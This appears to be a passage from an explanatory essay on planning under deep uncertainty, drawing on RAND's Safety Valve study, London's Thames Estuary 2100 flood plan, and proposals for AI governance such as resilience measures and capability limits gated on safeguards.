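Lempert and colleagues then tried plans that set targets. Under one of them, policymakers had to make technology get cleaner as fast as the economy grew, and could adjust their efforts every year. The computer searched for the worst case and found a future in which cleaning up the South cost about ten times as much as such measures had cost in the past. Sticking to the target in that future wrecked the South's economy. So the next plan, called Safety Valve, let policymakers relax the target whenever the cost went above 1% of GDP.

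Safety Valve did badly in 51 of 2,278 test futures. That is about 2% of them, but it doesn't mean a 2% chance of failure, because nobody knows how likely each future is. Lempert and colleagues turned the question round and asked how likely the 51 would have to be before another plan became the better bet. They found that each would have to be nearly ten times as likely as each of the rest. The combined chance of the 51 would then be about

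(10 × 51) / (10 × 51 + 2,227) = 19%

Someone who thinks the chance is lower than that should prefer Safety Valve. Decision-makers still have to judge a probability, but that is one question about a plan they understand instead of dozens about the whole century. The study was only a demonstration, and Lempert and colleagues say it wasn't detailed enough to base policy on.

### London's flood plan

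Safety Valve is an adaptive plan, in which the people carrying it out agree in advance what to watch and what to do when it changes. Lempert and colleagues think most robust long-range plans will be adaptive. A real example is Thames Estuary 2100, the plan to protect London from tidal floods until the end of the century and beyond.

The Thames Barrier is a row of gates across the river in east London. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, closes them when it expects a dangerously high tide. Walls further upstream hold back ordinary tides. As the sea rises, more tides will be too high for those walls, so the agency will have to close the gates more often. If it closed them more than about 50 times a year on average, it would struggle to keep them reliable. Raising the walls would let it leave the gates open on more tides. So the agency works out when the average will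 reach 50 and aims to have raised the walls by then.

The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first ten years, lists ten things the agency tracks, including sea level, the condition of the walls and attitudes to flood risk. According to *Taking an adaptive approach*, also from the agency, it checks for changes every five years and updates the plan every ten. The agency has already decided how high the walls must be at each stage, so only the dates change if the sea rises faster or slower than expected.

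A good trigger must not be set off by random variation. The agency closed the barrier 50 times in the year from mid-2013, but by 2020 it had closed it more than ten times in only two other years. It found no statistically significant upward trend. If it had treated that one year's closures as the signal to raise the walls, it might have raised them decades too early.

Sea level gave a clearer warning. At Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, the sea rose by about 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018. The agency also adopted a higher projection for the rest of the century and a higher estimate of today's ordinary high tides. *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* and the agency's other guidance give the new deadlines:

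| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the walls downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Raise the walls upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Have the upgraded or new barrier working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise the upstream walls again | 2100 | 2090 |

The agency also reopened a choice it had nearly made. In 2012 it favoured either upgrading the barrier or building a new one at Long Reach, further down the river. By 2023 the costs and benefits of the options had become so similar that it decided to keep all of them open. *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven, four of which are nearly equal. But until the agency chooses, it needs rights to the land for every option, in an estuary where many other people want to build.

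The plan may now face a harder test. The agency published a summary of its 15-year review on 6 August 2026, according to its page *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). Eleven days later, RIA Novosti's *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Britain would have to replace the barrier 20 years earlier than planned. If that means 2050 instead of 2070, moving the dates won't be enough. The 2023 update allowed 30 years between choosing an option and having it in operation, so the choice would have been due by 2020. Even with the 20 years allowed in the 2012 plan, it would be due by 2030.

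### Steering without predicting

People also manage without long forecasts by correcting their course as they go. Heninger and Johnson's *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) argues that chaos limits what even an unboundedly intelligent machine could predict. Several readers replied that capable agents steer events towards situations they can handle rather than relying on predicting everything. Similarly, people who can't forecast next month's weather build houses that withstand most weather. Another reader pointed out that someone with a trustworthy superintelligence would ask it for plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. By this standard, the long, fragile strategy of Barak and Edelman's imaginary AI chief executive would be a poor one, even if it were clever.

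Suppose a ship's distance from its course doubles every hour if nobody touches the rudder. An error of one metre would grow to more than 1,000 kilometres in 20 hours, so nobody could forecast where an unattended ship would be the next day. But if the crew can bring the ship back to within a metre of its course every hour, it will never be more than two metres off. If they can correct it only every ten hours, it will drift about a kilometre off course between corrections.

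One reader of the essay objected that nobody can control what they can't predict. This is true of each correction, since the crew must predict where the ship will go in the next hour if they turn the rudder. Steering therefore replaces one long forecast with many short ones about the effects of the crew's own actions. The crew also need to know where they want to go. A planner who doesn't know which distant outcomes would be good can keep correcting the course without ending up anywhere better.

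Other people can steer too. Another comment on the essay argued that agents who react faster can cancel out someone's influence even if they are much less intelligent. If a rival crew wanted to go elsewhere and could move the rudder every ten minutes, the first crew's hourly corrections would achieve little.

Planners also cannot keep correcting a plan after they are gone. The Environment Agency may well exist in 2070, but nobody alive today will be making corrections in 2300. Lempert and colleagues accept this, and define the aim of long-range policy as choosing actions now that shape the options of later generations. A planner can leave those generations money, knowledge and working institutions, but they will decide which direction to take.

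### Two proposals for AI

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that experts disagree too much about AI for governments to rely on anyone's estimates of the risk. They recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit harm and recover from it, whatever form it takes. Governments could require companies to report accidents, protect whistleblowers and help people fix weaknesses in important software. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few developers, partly because a failure at one of them could then affect everyone.

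These measures would help in many futures. But Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would give institutions time to adjust. That is itself a long-range forecast, and if it is wrong, resilience might come too late.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed something closer to the Thames plan in November 2026, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They want AI companies to agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and companies could pass each one only after showing they had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring AI's ability by how well a model predicts text, an idea that came from their colleague Pachocki. Nobody would have to forecast when AI would reach a limit. But people would have to judge whether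 safeguards are adequate, whereas the Environment Agency can count how often it closes the barrier.

### When there is no time to adapt

An adaptive plan works only if the warning comes early enough. Suppose a new barrier takes 30 years to build and the sea is rising by 3.6 millimetres a year. Builders must start while the sea is still 10.8 centimetres below the dangerous level. If the rise then speeds up to 10 millimetres a year, the sea will reach that level in about 11 years, and the barrier will be 19 years late. So adaptive planners need a forecast, but only for as long as their slowest step takes. The town with the raisable wall needs a forecast of perhaps five years, and the Environment Agency needs one of about 30.

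Some disasters come with no useful warning. A government can't learn from a nuclear war and then adjust its plan for preventing one. Lempert and colleagues' method can still help, because it uses a model to look for failures before anyone acts. But it can only find failures that the model can represent.

When a mistake would be permanent, a planner can wait by default and act only after someone has shown that acting is safe. The limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed would work this way, since a company that couldn't show its safeguards were adequate would have to stop. Stopping takes much less time than inventing a safeguard, so the planner needs less advance warning. But waiting can also be irreversible. If the Environment Agency waits too long to secure land for a new barrier, someone may build on it first.

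### Choosing which futures to test

Robust decision making doesn't require anyone to say which future is likeliest, but someone has to decide which ones to include. Suppose the town's engineers add a fourth future in which the sea rises so fast that the town can't raise its wall in time:

| Plan | Cost if the sea rises very fast | Regret | Largest regret in all four futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 2,000 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
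| High wall | 700 | 0 | 300 |
| Low wall that can be raised | 1,200 | 500 | 500 |

The high wall now has the smallest worst-case regret. An engineer who wanted a high wall could get it by insisting that the fourth future be included, and one who wanted to save money could dismiss that future as absurd. They would still be arguing about probabilities, but less openly.

Lempert and colleagues advise including doubtful futures at first, because leaving out an important one does more damage than including an impossible one. Analysts can examine a strange future more closely later if it affects the choice. The town could then work out how likely the fourth future, the very fast rise, must be to make the high wall the better bet, as Lempert and colleagues did with Safety Valve. If the other three futures are equally likely, the average regret across them is 50 for the raisable wall and 140 for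 the high wall. The high wall is then the better bet only if the very fast rise has more than about a 15% chance.

Surprises that nobody thinks of remain a problem. Lempert and colleagues asked RAND staff from different fields to invent events that might defeat Safety Valve, such as a sudden technological advance, and then tested the plan against those events. This widens the range of futures, but the range still depends on what a few people in one organisation can imagine.

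### Rivals who respond to the plan

Unlike the sea that London's flood plan guards against, a rival might study a plan and look for its weaknesses. In the pollution study, Safety Valve failed in about 2% of the test futures. A rival who wanted the plan to fail and could choose the future would choose one of those, however well the plan did in the other 98%. The share of futures in which a plan succeeds is therefore a much less useful guide against an opponent than against the weather. The worst outcome the opponent is able to cause deserves more attention.

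A published trigger can also lead rivals to work around it. If a government announces that it will build more missiles once its neighbour has 100, the neighbour may stop at 99, which may be just what the government wanted. But the neighbour may also put its money into submarines, which the announcement didn't mention. Governments could keep their triggers secret, but then the threat wouldn't deter anyone.

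Sometimes a planner does better by refusing to adapt. Lempert and colleagues mention the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly can't swerve will win, unless the other driver has also made swerving impossible. They also warn that leaders may call a plan adaptive just to put off a hard choice until someone else has to make it.

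They can include rivals by treating the behaviour of future decision-makers as one more unknown and looking for plans that hold up against many kinds of behaviour. This avoids some of the difficulty that Foster and Young found, because the planner doesn't have to predict the rival's next move. But the computer tests only the responses the analysts wrote into the model, and a rival has years to think of others.

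### Getting everyone to act

Even a plan with clear triggers can fail if the people who have to act don't. The Environment Agency inspects more than 3,000 walls and embankments along the Thames but is responsible for maintaining only 12% of them, or 39% by length. Other organisations and landowners are responsible for the rest. In most of London, an 1879 law lets the agency repair a neglected wall and bill the owner. Further down the estuary, the agency has no express power to make owners do the work.

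States usually have even less power over one another. Suppose ten governments agree on a plan, and all ten must approve its next step when the trigger comes. If each has a 90% chance of approving, independently of the others, the chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A plan that looked robust in a computer model would then stall about two times in three. Agreement may also be hardest when the trigger comes, because by then each government will know what it would lose by taking the step.

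Governments can reduce this problem by agreeing on the voting rule before they know who will lose. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that restricted CFCs, experts review the evidence at least every four years. A two-thirds majority can then tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds every member. If the ten governments had a similar rule requiring only seven approvals, the chance of going ahead would rise from 35% to about 99%.

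But a government has to accept such a rule first, and it can usually leave the treaty later. The OpenAI proposal would need an equivalent rule for deciding when safeguards are adequate. A company that reached a limit first would want its safeguards judged adequate, while its competitors would gain from any delay.
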